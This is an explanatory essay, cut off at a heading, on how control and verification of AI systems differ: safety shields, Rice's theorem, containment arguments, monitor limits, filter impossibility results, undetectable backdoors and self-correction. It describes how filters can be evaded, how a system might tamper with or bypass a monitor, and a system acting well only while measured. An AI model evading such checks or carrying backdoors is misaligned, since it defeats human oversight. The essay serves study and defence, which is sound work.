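# Can an AI system be controlled without being verified, or verified without being controlled?

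## What do control and verification mean, and how can they come apart?

Control and verification are two of the main ways engineers try to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe. Control is the ability to keep a system's effects within set limits and to stop, correct or redirect it, whatever it is disposed to do. Verification means establishing, by proof, test or inspection, that the system has a stated property. Older machines usually have both. For example, a lift has an emergency brake, and an inspector has tested the lift and the brake.

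Control and verification are both harder to achieve with AI systems. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, gets its behaviour from training on vast amounts of data, not from rules written by a programmer that an inspector could read. Developers also increasingly run these models as agents, which take long series of actions on computers with little human attention, and it is hard for people to intervene when they aren't watching. So it matters a good deal whether either control or verification can make up for the lack of the other.

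### The 2015 division

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides research on robust AI into four areas, according to how a system can fail, and treats verification and control as separate areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns the possibility that a system meets its formal requirements and still behaves in unwanted ways ("Did I build the right system?"). Security concerns deliberate manipulation by people with no authority over the system. Control concerns meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

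Validity needs a heading of its own because a system can meet its specification, the exact statement of the property it is supposed to have, and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner requires it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can also empty its dirt container. It will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. A proof that the robot meets this requirement could be flawless, but the requirement should have been about the state of the floor. Russell and colleagues add that nobody can verify the specification in the same way, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

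The questions for verification and control differ in subject as well as timing. "Did I build the system right?" is about knowledge, while "Can I fix it?" is about ability. People can have an ability without knowing it. A householder who has never touched the main water valve may have control over the water but no evidence of it. People can also have knowledge without ability, as when astronomers predict tomorrow's sunrise to within moments but can do nothing to change it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the sunrise to make this point. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise even though it is dependable.

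Control is about the power people have over a system, while verification is about what they know of it, so a system can be under control without anyone having shown that it is. This is little help to the person who has to decide whether to switch the system on, because they have only evidence to go by.

Later definitions keep the distinction but define verification more loosely. For Russell and colleagues, it meant high confidence that a system satisfies formal constraints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes any "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. Verification in this sense comes in degrees, with brief testing near the weak end and mathematical proof at the strong end.

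The same glossary describes control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Monitoring alone does not give anyone the power to intervene. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), a paper on automatic safeguards, distinguishes run-time verification, which detects violations of a stated property while the system is executing, from run-time enforcement, which also overwrites them so that the property continues to hold. The same program in the same place could do either job, but enforcement requires the authority to overrule the system.

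### The difference in symbols

Logicians write S ⊨ R to mean that S satisfies the property R. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) explains that S may be a program or an abstract model of something more complicated, and that engineers usually add an explicit description of the environment, E, when the system reacts to its surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) treats formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to be checked. The procedure outputs yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property.

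Let Env be the class of environments under consideration. The verification claim about a system S is:

E, S ⊨ R, for every E in Env

In words, this one system meets requirement R in every environment of the stated kind. (The stated kind is where the assumptions behind a proof enter.)

Now put a safety layer around the system. A safety layer is a separate mechanism that can block, replace or stop the system's actions. Call it W, write W(S) for the system with the layer around it, and let Sys be some broad class of systems. The control claim is:

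E, W(S) ⊨ R, for every S in Sys and every E in Env

In words, whichever system from the class sits inside the layer, the combination meets R.

S plays a different role in each claim. In the verification claim, S is a particular program or trained model, so if the developer retrains the model, the result is a new S and verification starts again. In the control claim, S is a variable and only W is fixed. Knowing that control holds therefore means having verified W, which a person can do while knowing almost nothing about S.

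A small case from Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, is simple enough to check by hand. A controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The signal p is 1 when an emergency vehicle is approaching and 0 otherwise. The controller's outputs h and f, for the highway and the farm road, are 1 for green and 0 for red. The controller itself may be very complicated, with sensors, pedestrian buttons, links to other crossings and an allowance for the weather, and engineers may have no hope of verifying it. Two requirements matter here. Both roads must never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle is coming. The layer takes h and f from the controller and sends these values to the lamps instead:

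h′ = (not p) and h

f′ = (not p) and (not h) and f

If p is 1, h′ and f′ are both 0 and every light is red. If p is 0, then h′ equals h, and f′ can be 1 only when h is 0, so the two roads cannot both have green. This verifies W completely, because it covers all eight combinations of p, h and f, and it uses no facts about how the controller works. A controller that chose its colours at random, or one whose programmer wanted a crash, would be just as harmless behind this layer. The layer leaves the controller's choice unchanged in the four combinations that already satisfy the requirements.

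Bloem and colleagues call a shield "generic" if it works for any design that has the properties engineers already know to hold. They point out that certifiers then need to examine only the shield, or the procedure that generates it. They also define a weaker kind of shield, which works for one given design. The claim that a single layer works for every system is much stronger than the claim that each system has some layer that works for it. If engineers have to tailor the layer to the system, they must know the system, so they still need some verification of S.

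Membership in Sys also implicitly requires that a system act on the world only through W. The traffic controller meets this condition because it has no other route to the lamps. An AI agent that writes and runs programs may have another route, depending on the installation, and someone has to check that before the control claim means much.

### Limiting and steering

An even simpler layer for the crossing would hold every light at red forever. It would meet both requirements with any controller, but it would be useless. Bloem and colleagues rule it out by requiring that a shield interfere as little as possible. Still, this layer shows that the word "control" is ambiguous.

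Controlling a system can mean limiting it, which is keeping its effects inside some boundary, or steering it, which is getting it to do what somebody wants. A safety cage limits an industrial robot but doesn't make it weld the right seam. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) combine both senses in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI safety needs controllability as well as good training. They define a controllable system as one that an authority can halt, override, redirect or constrain while it is running. Halting and constraining limit the system, redirecting steers it, and overriding can do either. Chin and colleagues focus almost entirely on steering. They give the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

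The control claim fits limiting a system far better than steering one. Suppose R were "the system fills in the tax return correctly" and Sys contained every system. Sys would then include a system that hands in blank pages, and the layer would have to fill in the return itself. For a class that broad, a layer can guarantee only what it can achieve by blocking, replacing or stopping. Steering requires narrowing the class to systems that respond to instructions.

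ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats controllability as a property that lets a person or other outside agent intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. Because both conditions concern the system itself, steering it appears to require at least a little verification of it, whereas confining it requires hardly any. The specification recommends controllability partly for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully verify, and it includes a clause on how to verify controllability. These two positions are compatible because testing whether a system obeys a stop command is much narrower than testing everything it might do. People disagree about whether control or verification should come first.

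### Oversight and alignment

Two neighbouring terms often stand in for control, and neither means the same thing.

Regulations commonly call for "human oversight" of AI. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the word "oversight" and found that many treat it as interchangeable with control. Manheim and Homewood borrow an older definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In their account, control operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to do better next time. A bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment as it happens. It exercises oversight when it finds the fraud a day later and reverses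 the transaction, which works because the bank can undo the payment at an acceptable cost. When the harm is permanent, oversight after the event can only help prevent similar harm to others.

Some oversight happens early, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults. But finding a fault doesn't prevent harm unless somebody acts on it, and Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight always ultimately depends on control.

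Their scheme lists formal verification among the technical means of control, alongside sandboxes and programmed limits. This is consistent, since they sort methods largely by timing and a proof comes before any failure. But it fits poorly with the difference between knowledge and power, because a proof leaves the system as free to act as it was before. If one of the proof's assumptions turned out to be false, the proof would give nobody a way to intervene.

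Researchers disagree about whether alignment is enough for control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Uuk and colleagues' view, a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, but alignment is not necessary for control because good enough safety measures might control an unaligned system. Li and colleagues write that aligned behaviour does not by itself guarantee that anyone can stop a deployed agent.

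This conflict is partly about words. Uuk and colleagues describe a perfect case, whereas Li and colleagues mean the product of present training methods, which may be safe on average but still fail to yield when someone needs it to. On the substance, Li and colleagues have the stronger argument. An aligned system stops on request because it is disposed to stop, and without that disposition its alignment would no longer restrain it, whereas a cage holds a robot whatever program the robot runs. If control means power over a system *whatever it is disposed to do*, then alignment is a property of the system and not a kind of control. Anyone who relies on alignment alone must either verify that the system has it or hope that it does.

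Uuk and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It covers cases where developers can no longer reliably "predict or steer" a system. Here too it helps to separate predicting from steering, because developers who have lost the knowledge to predict a system may still be able to switch it off.

### What there is to verify

The question "Has anyone verified it?" is incomplete without saying what "it" is, because "it" could mean the AI system, its safety layer or a single answer.

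Checking a single answer is the most modest of these. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, and the check is equally valid whether the program is brilliant, broken or malicious. But it gives no assurance about the program's answer for the next number, whereas the verification claim holds "for every E in Env".

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) shows how easily different objects of verification can be conflated. It lists program code written by AI, AI scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools) and containment measures as things that researchers might formally prove to meet precise specifications. Code written by an AI is an answer, while a containment measure is a safety layer. Researchers could prove that either meets its specification without examining the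 model that wrote the code or is being contained.

A sceptic might reply that the distinction between control and verification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. On this view, W(S) is itself a system, so verifying a layer is just verifying a larger system, and control is the same thing as verification. The 2025 edition partly concedes this, saying that whether an external filter on a language model counts as part of the system or as a control over it depends on the choice of boundary. Manheim and Homewood make the same observation about a production line whose last step is a human quality check, which can be described as an automated line followed by an inspector or as a single system that includes a person.

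The reply is correct about the labels, but it doesn't address the amount of work verification takes. Wherever we draw the system's boundary, the proof for the crossing covers only two short formulas and nothing inside the controller. An engineer who calls the whole assembly "the system" has still verified it by examining only W, a tiny part of it. Safety engineers use the term "trusted base" for the parts that must work correctly for a safety claim to hold, however the other parts behave. In practice, verifying a system directly and verifying a layer around it differ in the size of that base.

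Power over a system and knowledge about it can combine in four ways. In the table below, "verified" refers only to the system itself, not to any layer around it.

| | Somebody has verified the system | Nobody has verified the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody can limit or stop it** | A hospital infusion pump that has passed its tests, with a nurse who can switch it off | An unfamiliar dog on a short lead |
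| **Nobody can limit or stop it** | A slow-release tablet that the patient has already swallowed | An unfamiliar dog running loose |

The infusion pump resembles one of Manheim and Homewood's examples. It has fixed dose ranges and flow rates, and people monitor it continuously. The tablet is verified but not controlled. The manufacturer has measured how fast it dissolves, but nobody can slow it down once the patient has swallowed it. This isn't a problem if the tests were sound and the patient resembles the people in them, but it can be a problem if the patient reacts unexpectedly.

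A dog on a lead is the reverse case. The walker may know nothing about its temper, but passers-by are safe as long as the lead holds. The table doesn't show whether anyone has checked the lead. If a frayed lead happens to hold, the walker has control that nobody has verified, and finds out whether it will hold only when the dog pulls. The lead also does little to steer the dog, since it keeps the dog near the walker but can't make it fetch the newspaper.

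### Five strategies

Developers and researchers use five main strategies to try to make AI systems safe, and each relies on control, verification or both.

- Monitoring: a person or a program watches the system's actions, or the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of trouble.
- Sandboxing: the developer runs the system in an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside.
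- Tripwires: the developer fixes a condition in advance, and if the condition occurs, a set response follows, such as a shutdown or a halt to training.
- Interpretability audits: researchers read a finished model's internal workings in search of hidden faults or aims.
- Formal guarantees: engineers prove mathematically that the system meets its specification under stated assumptions.

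## If no method can verify every system, can an unverified system still be controlled?

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved a theorem that rules out a universal verifier, a procedure that could take any program and correctly report whether it was safe. Some researchers have gone on to argue that people could not control a sufficiently intelligent machine. That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a universal verifier, though it is closer to the truth when the aim is to prevent harm in general rather than a narrower event.

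### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as "it never outputs a negative number", but not to properties of its code, such as the number of lines. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for every non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can correctly determine in a finite time, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

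The proof relies on an earlier result of Alan Turing's. No algorithm can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops on I or runs forever. Suppose that somebody has a checker for a property P. Consider a program that runs forever without any output, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Since P is non-trivial, some other program G has it. Now take any T and I, and write a program Q that does the following with its own input x:

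1. Run T on I and throw away the result.
2. Run G on x and output whatever G outputs.

If T stops on I, then Q reaches the second step and behaves exactly like G, so Q has P. If T never stops, Q never gets past the first step and outputs nothing, so it lacks P. Running the checker on Q would therefore determine whether T stops on I. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

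*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of permitted behaviours. A "universal alignment verifier" would decide, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to that set. Even without a universal verifier, a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to verify, and so are many longer ones. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

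### The argument that nobody could contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue against the hope of controlling a machine far more intelligent than any human. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. They considered whether engineers could guarantee containment in the best case, where they had already written down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies.

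Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containment requires a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running the program R on the input D will harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run if and only if Harm returns no. To show that Harm cannot exist, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then executes HarmHumans(). HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops, so a working Harm function would solve Turing's halting problem, which is unsolvable.

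The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence needs a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted classes of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think people would want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, which would rule out such restrictions.

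*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) discusses the objection that real computers, unlike Turing's machines, have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so in principle somebody could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. The objection is correct but of little practical help, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

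### Finite networks

The obstacle to verifying a finite neural network, then, is time. In many networks, each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a network might have one input x and two such nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output the first minus the second. Proving that the output always equals the input requires checking only two cases. If x is positive or zero, the output is x − 0, and if x is negative, it is 0 − (−x), both of which equal x. In larger networks, each extra node can double the number of cases.

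Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that anyone will find one. Katz and colleagues still verified some networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks they tested has 300 ReLU nodes, so a naive proof could need 2^300 cases, but they wrote a solver that splits the problem into cases only when it has to. The solver proved several properties, including that the system always reports the way clear if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

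In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses such results to argue for a trilemma in which a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three, if the alignment property covers an open-ended range of inputs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the system's size.

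The computational part of the argument uses the NP-hardness result for ordinary networks and Rice's theorem for architectures that can carry out any computation. Agarwal points out that deployed language models don't belong to the second group, because they have finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in at once).

The other half of the trilemma concerns evidence. Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever that number exceeds some threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a finite set of tests that misses this interval cannot distinguish them. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes the verifier can only try inputs. Anyone who can read the thresholds can tell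 the two systems apart. Agarwal's own experiment uses a verifier that reads the network's weights. For a small trained network, it certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the intended range, and so infinitely many inputs, without testing each one. On the largest regions it returned no verdict.

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied how hard it is to tell whether a transformer accepts any input at all. If "accept" stands for "do something forbidden", the problem is to tell whether any input triggers forbidden behaviour. They proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. It is therefore proven to be intractable, whereas NP-complete problems are only believed to be.

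Bergsträßer and colleagues assume a simplified transformer, in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. Their hard cases are networks that count to enormous numbers. In one family, network size grows only polynomially with n, but the network accepts no input shorter than 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 9, this minimum length is far longer than any context window could be. A deployed model will never receive such an input, but checking every input it could receive may still take too long.

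These are all worst-case results. Any general method must fail, or take far too long, on *some* system, but not necessarily the one an engineer is working on. Großmann (2026) makes this point in a survey of the field, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, but adds that worst-case analysis is right for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That seems fair. An engineer who writes code by hand can choose a style that makes proof easy, but developers who train a large network have much less choice, since ordinary training selects for performance and not for ease of checking.

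### A gate on spending

Sorting programs into safe and unsafe is a different task from making them safe. A safety layer can keep a program within a requirement even if no one knows whether the program would meet it on its own.

Suppose a program can order payments from an account and has a budget of £100. No method can decide, for every such program, whether it will ever overspend. Given any program T and input I, somebody can write a program that runs T on I and then orders a payment of £101. Without a safeguard, this program overspends if and only if T stops.

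Now put a gate between the program and the account. The gate stores one number, r, the money remaining, which starts at 100. When the program orders a payment of a pounds, the gate applies this rule:

- If 0 < a ≤ r, make the payment and reduce r by a.
- Otherwise, refuse and leave r as it is.

If the program orders payments of £60, £50 and £40 in that order, the gate pays the £60, refuses the £50 and pays the £40. No program can overspend, because the remaining budget, r, plus the total spent is always £100. The sum starts at £100, each payment lowers r and raises the total spent by the same amount, and a refusal changes neither. Since r never falls below 0, the total spent never exceeds £100.

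This proof uses no facts about the program, so it covers the program that runs T on I, even though nobody may ever know whether that program will try to spend its £101. The gate itself does need verifying. If its designer had left out the condition 0 < a, an order for minus £50 would have raised r to 150. The program must also have no way to reach the money except through the gate.

The same remedy works on the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. A controller can let HaltHarm run and refuse its call to HarmHumans(). Their theorem is still true, because their Control function has to decide about the whole run before it begins. They also define a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't meet this definition, and neither does leaving a dangerous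 machine switched off. Their proof rules out perfectly sorting harmful runs from harmless ones in advance, but containment in the ordinary sense requires much less. Großmann cites the theorem as a limit on judging actions at run time, but the proof concerns predictions made before the program starts.

### What watching and halting can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out how far mechanisms like the gate can go. He considers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it if it is about to break a policy. He notes that replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference. Such a mechanism has information only about the program's steps so far, not about its future or what it would have done in other circumstances.

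A forbidden run must therefore become irreparably bad at some definite step, or the mechanism would never have grounds to halt it. Let G be the set of permitted runs, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. Schneider shows that watching and halting can enforce G only if it meets this condition:

If σ ∉ G, then there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ G for every continuation τ.

This means that every forbidden run has a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. Computer scientists call such a G a safety property, meaning that some "bad thing" never happens. Staying within a budget is a safety property, because overspending happens at a particular payment.

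A monitor that works by halting a system cannot enforce a policy that requires something good to happen eventually. Schneider's example is a customer who pays for a service. Once the money has arrived, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving the customer, but the seller can still do nothing. However long the customer has waited, the service might still come, so there is never a step at which the policy has definitely been violated. Even if there were, halting the seller would not produce the service. Engineers can sometimes get round this by restating the policy. If a third party holds the payment, "the seller never receives money before serving the customer" is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce. The customer may still go without the service, but won't have paid the seller for it.

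A monitor also cannot enforce a safety property if it has no way to prevent the bad event. "No user waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since the sixty-first second is a definite bad event. Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce a policy of this kind, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Halting would work if the limit were 60 steps of the program.

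The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, and the designers must have identified every way the program can perform a restricted action. For instance, a monitor might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file. This protects the file only if the designers have found every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deep inside the system.

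### When the bad thing is harm

A gate can prevent an event only if it can recognise the step that leads to it. This makes "nobody comes to harm" hard to enforce, even though it looks like a safety property because harm happens at a particular time. A gate can check an order for £101 against a spending limit because the order contains the amount, but an order for £40 worth of weedkiller looks the same whether the weedkiller will be used on a garden path or to poison someone. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof assumes an explicit operation called HarmHumans(), which a gate could refuse, but actions in the world don't come with such labels.

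Sometimes the facts that make an action harmful don't exist yet. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same assistance becomes dangerous. Examining every detail of the original request would have revealed no reason to block it. Like Schneider's monitor with the clock, a gate that has let a harmful step through can't stop the consequences by stopping the program.

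Schneider's analysis does offer a workaround, because a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any weaker policy that follows from it. Engineers who cannot recognise harmful purchases can forbid a wider class that they can recognise, such as all purchases of chemicals. This also blocks many harmless purchases, and in the extreme case it means forbidding everything. Somebody must also judge whether the wider class includes all the harmful purchases, which is a question of validity that cannot be settled by a proof about the gate. Gates therefore work well for controlling money, permissions and destinations, but they control harm only to the extent that people can express it in those terms.

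### The limits of filters

The alternative to a crude rule is a filter meant to detect harm directly, either from a user's prompt to a language model or from the model's output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that both kinds of filter have limits. The paper requires a prompt filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that rejects everything.

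Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that anyone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time. If they do exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model can be led to harmful outputs by a source of hostile prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent source. The restriction to faster filters is reasonable, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

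A companion theorem covers outputs. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

In both theorems, Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist, and they accept that the ones they construct may be contrived. They also observe that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to judge, which is why the gate on spending works. Their broader conclusion, that no filter outside a model's internals can make it safe, goes further than their proofs, which count against a filter that would work for every model while still letting innocent users through. A developer who relies on a filter to catch harm must therefore know something about the model behind it.

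### Removing a flaw without finding it

Cryptographers have found an even clearer gap between knowing about a flaw and being able to deal with it. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the right key change a model's output by altering the input very slightly. Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

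*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two main theorems about detecting backdoors. The first covers an investigator who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that it is computationally infeasible to find a single input on which the original and altered versions differ, even when the investigator can compare the two. The second covers an investigator who has the complete network and the training data. If a certain cryptographic problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one when the training method is random Fourier features. The paper gives a similar result for a simple kind of ReLU network.

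These theorems are more troubling than the worst-case results because a dishonest trainer could produce the hard cases on purpose. But they apply only when the trainer is dishonest, and the ones that allow full access apply to much simpler networks than today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk of a backdoor, and called for research on neutralising backdoors without detecting them.

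Two years later, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that an unverified system can still be controlled for some tasks. It compares the defense to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea goes back to work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find 27 + 45, a user can pick a random number, say 61, and ask the program for 27 + 61 and 45 − 61. If the program correctly answers 88 and 84, the user then asks for 88 + 84. The correct answer, 72, is also the answer to 27 + 45. Each round takes three calls, so its result is wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time. A majority vote over many rounds with fresh random numbers will very probably be correct,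 even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

The 2024 theorems allow for a malicious trainer who puts errors in the worst possible places. One theorem covers tasks in which the true answer is close to a linear function of n input variables. If the supplied model is accurate on most inputs, the method gives an answer within a chosen margin of a fixed, clean answer for *every* input, including any the attacker has selected, with a negligible chance of failure. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no new data, whereas training a replacement would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But the supplied model must be about 20n times more precise than the final margin, and the attacker can still push the answer up or down within that margin.

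All the user still has to verify about the model is its average accuracy, which takes a modest number of random examples. Security depends only on the assumption that the task's true answers have a suitable mathematical form, such as being nearly linear. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody has shown that the tasks people give to language models have a suitable form.

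## Is it enough to check each answer instead of the system that gives it?

Self-correction needs a model that is usually right, but a model doesn't have to be usually right if people can check its answers themselves. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Under the conjecture, a map built from polynomials is reversible if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, so no two points should land in the same place. The model found a map in three variables whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to one place. Anyone with the formula can confirm this by ordinary algebra, without knowing anything about the model.

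Checking each answer is a third option besides verifying the system and controlling it. The system stays unverified, and people only need to be able to reject answers that fail the check. This is enough if the check is reliable and wrong answers are the only risk.

### Checking a program by questioning it

Some answers don't come with anything to check. Suppose a program compares two graphs, G and H, each a set of dots joined by lines, and reports whether H is G with its dots rearranged. The user can check a reported match by working out which dot corresponds to which and comparing the lines, but a report of no match leaves nothing to compare.

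*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) gives a way to check the "no" as well. The user secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the dots of the chosen graph at random, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If G and H are different, a correct program answers yes exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, a shuffled G is indistinguishable from a shuffled H, so the program has only a one-half chance of giving the answer that fits the coin toss. A false "no" therefore survives 20 rounds about once in a million times.

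In general, a checker in Blum and Kannan's sense takes a program P and an input x, and may run P on other inputs too. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x).
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it.

The definition doesn't specify what the checker should do when P(x) is right but P is wrong on other inputs, so acceptance applies only to that answer, not to the whole program. A research grant listed in the grant database Grantome describes the method as a compromise between verification, which is hard, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee. The checker also has to differ from the known ways of solving the problem, because otherwise it might repeat the program's mistake.

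### Repairing wrong answers

A checker can reject an answer but can't supply a better one. The random-number method that rescued a faulty adding program can, and it comes from Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Suppose P is meant to compute f(x) = ax mod p, the remainder when ax is divided by a prime p, and is wrong on 5 per cent of the inputs from 0 to p − 1. A user who wants f(x) picks a random r in the same range and computes:

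P(x + r) − P(r) mod p

If both calls return correct values, the result is a(x + r) − ar, which is ax. Because r is random, x + r is equally likely to be any input, so each call is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the result is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The user repeats this 11 times with a fresh r and takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least six tries are wrong, and the probability of that is at most:

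Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003

So even on an input where P alone is always wrong, the user gets the right answer at least 99.97 per cent of the time.

The user still needs a reason to believe the 5 per cent figure. One test is to pick random x and y and check whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). If it nearly always does, P agrees on most inputs with some function bx mod p. But b may not equal a. A program that always computed 2ax would pass every time, so the user also needs an outside fact, such as the true value of f(1). *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to make both the tester and the corrector as reliable as the user likes, short of certainty.

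All of this assumes that P is a fixed table of answers. If P's answers could depend on earlier questions, its errors on the two calls might depend on x, and the 10 per cent bound would no longer hold. The bound would also fail for a system that behaves well while somebody measures its error rate and differently afterwards. Self-correction therefore still requires an assumption about the system. A complete written proof doesn't, because the checker can read all of it without querying the system.

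### Two proofs by AI

The strongest current case for answer checking is mathematics written in Lean, a programming language whose software can check proofs step by step.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach unbounded speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that it can. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its energy stays bounded. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT‑6 Astra, took another 17 hours to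 write the proof in Lean and verify it.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's model Claude had finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written a full proof in a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the work took about eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose platform Claude used. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

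### What the kernel checks

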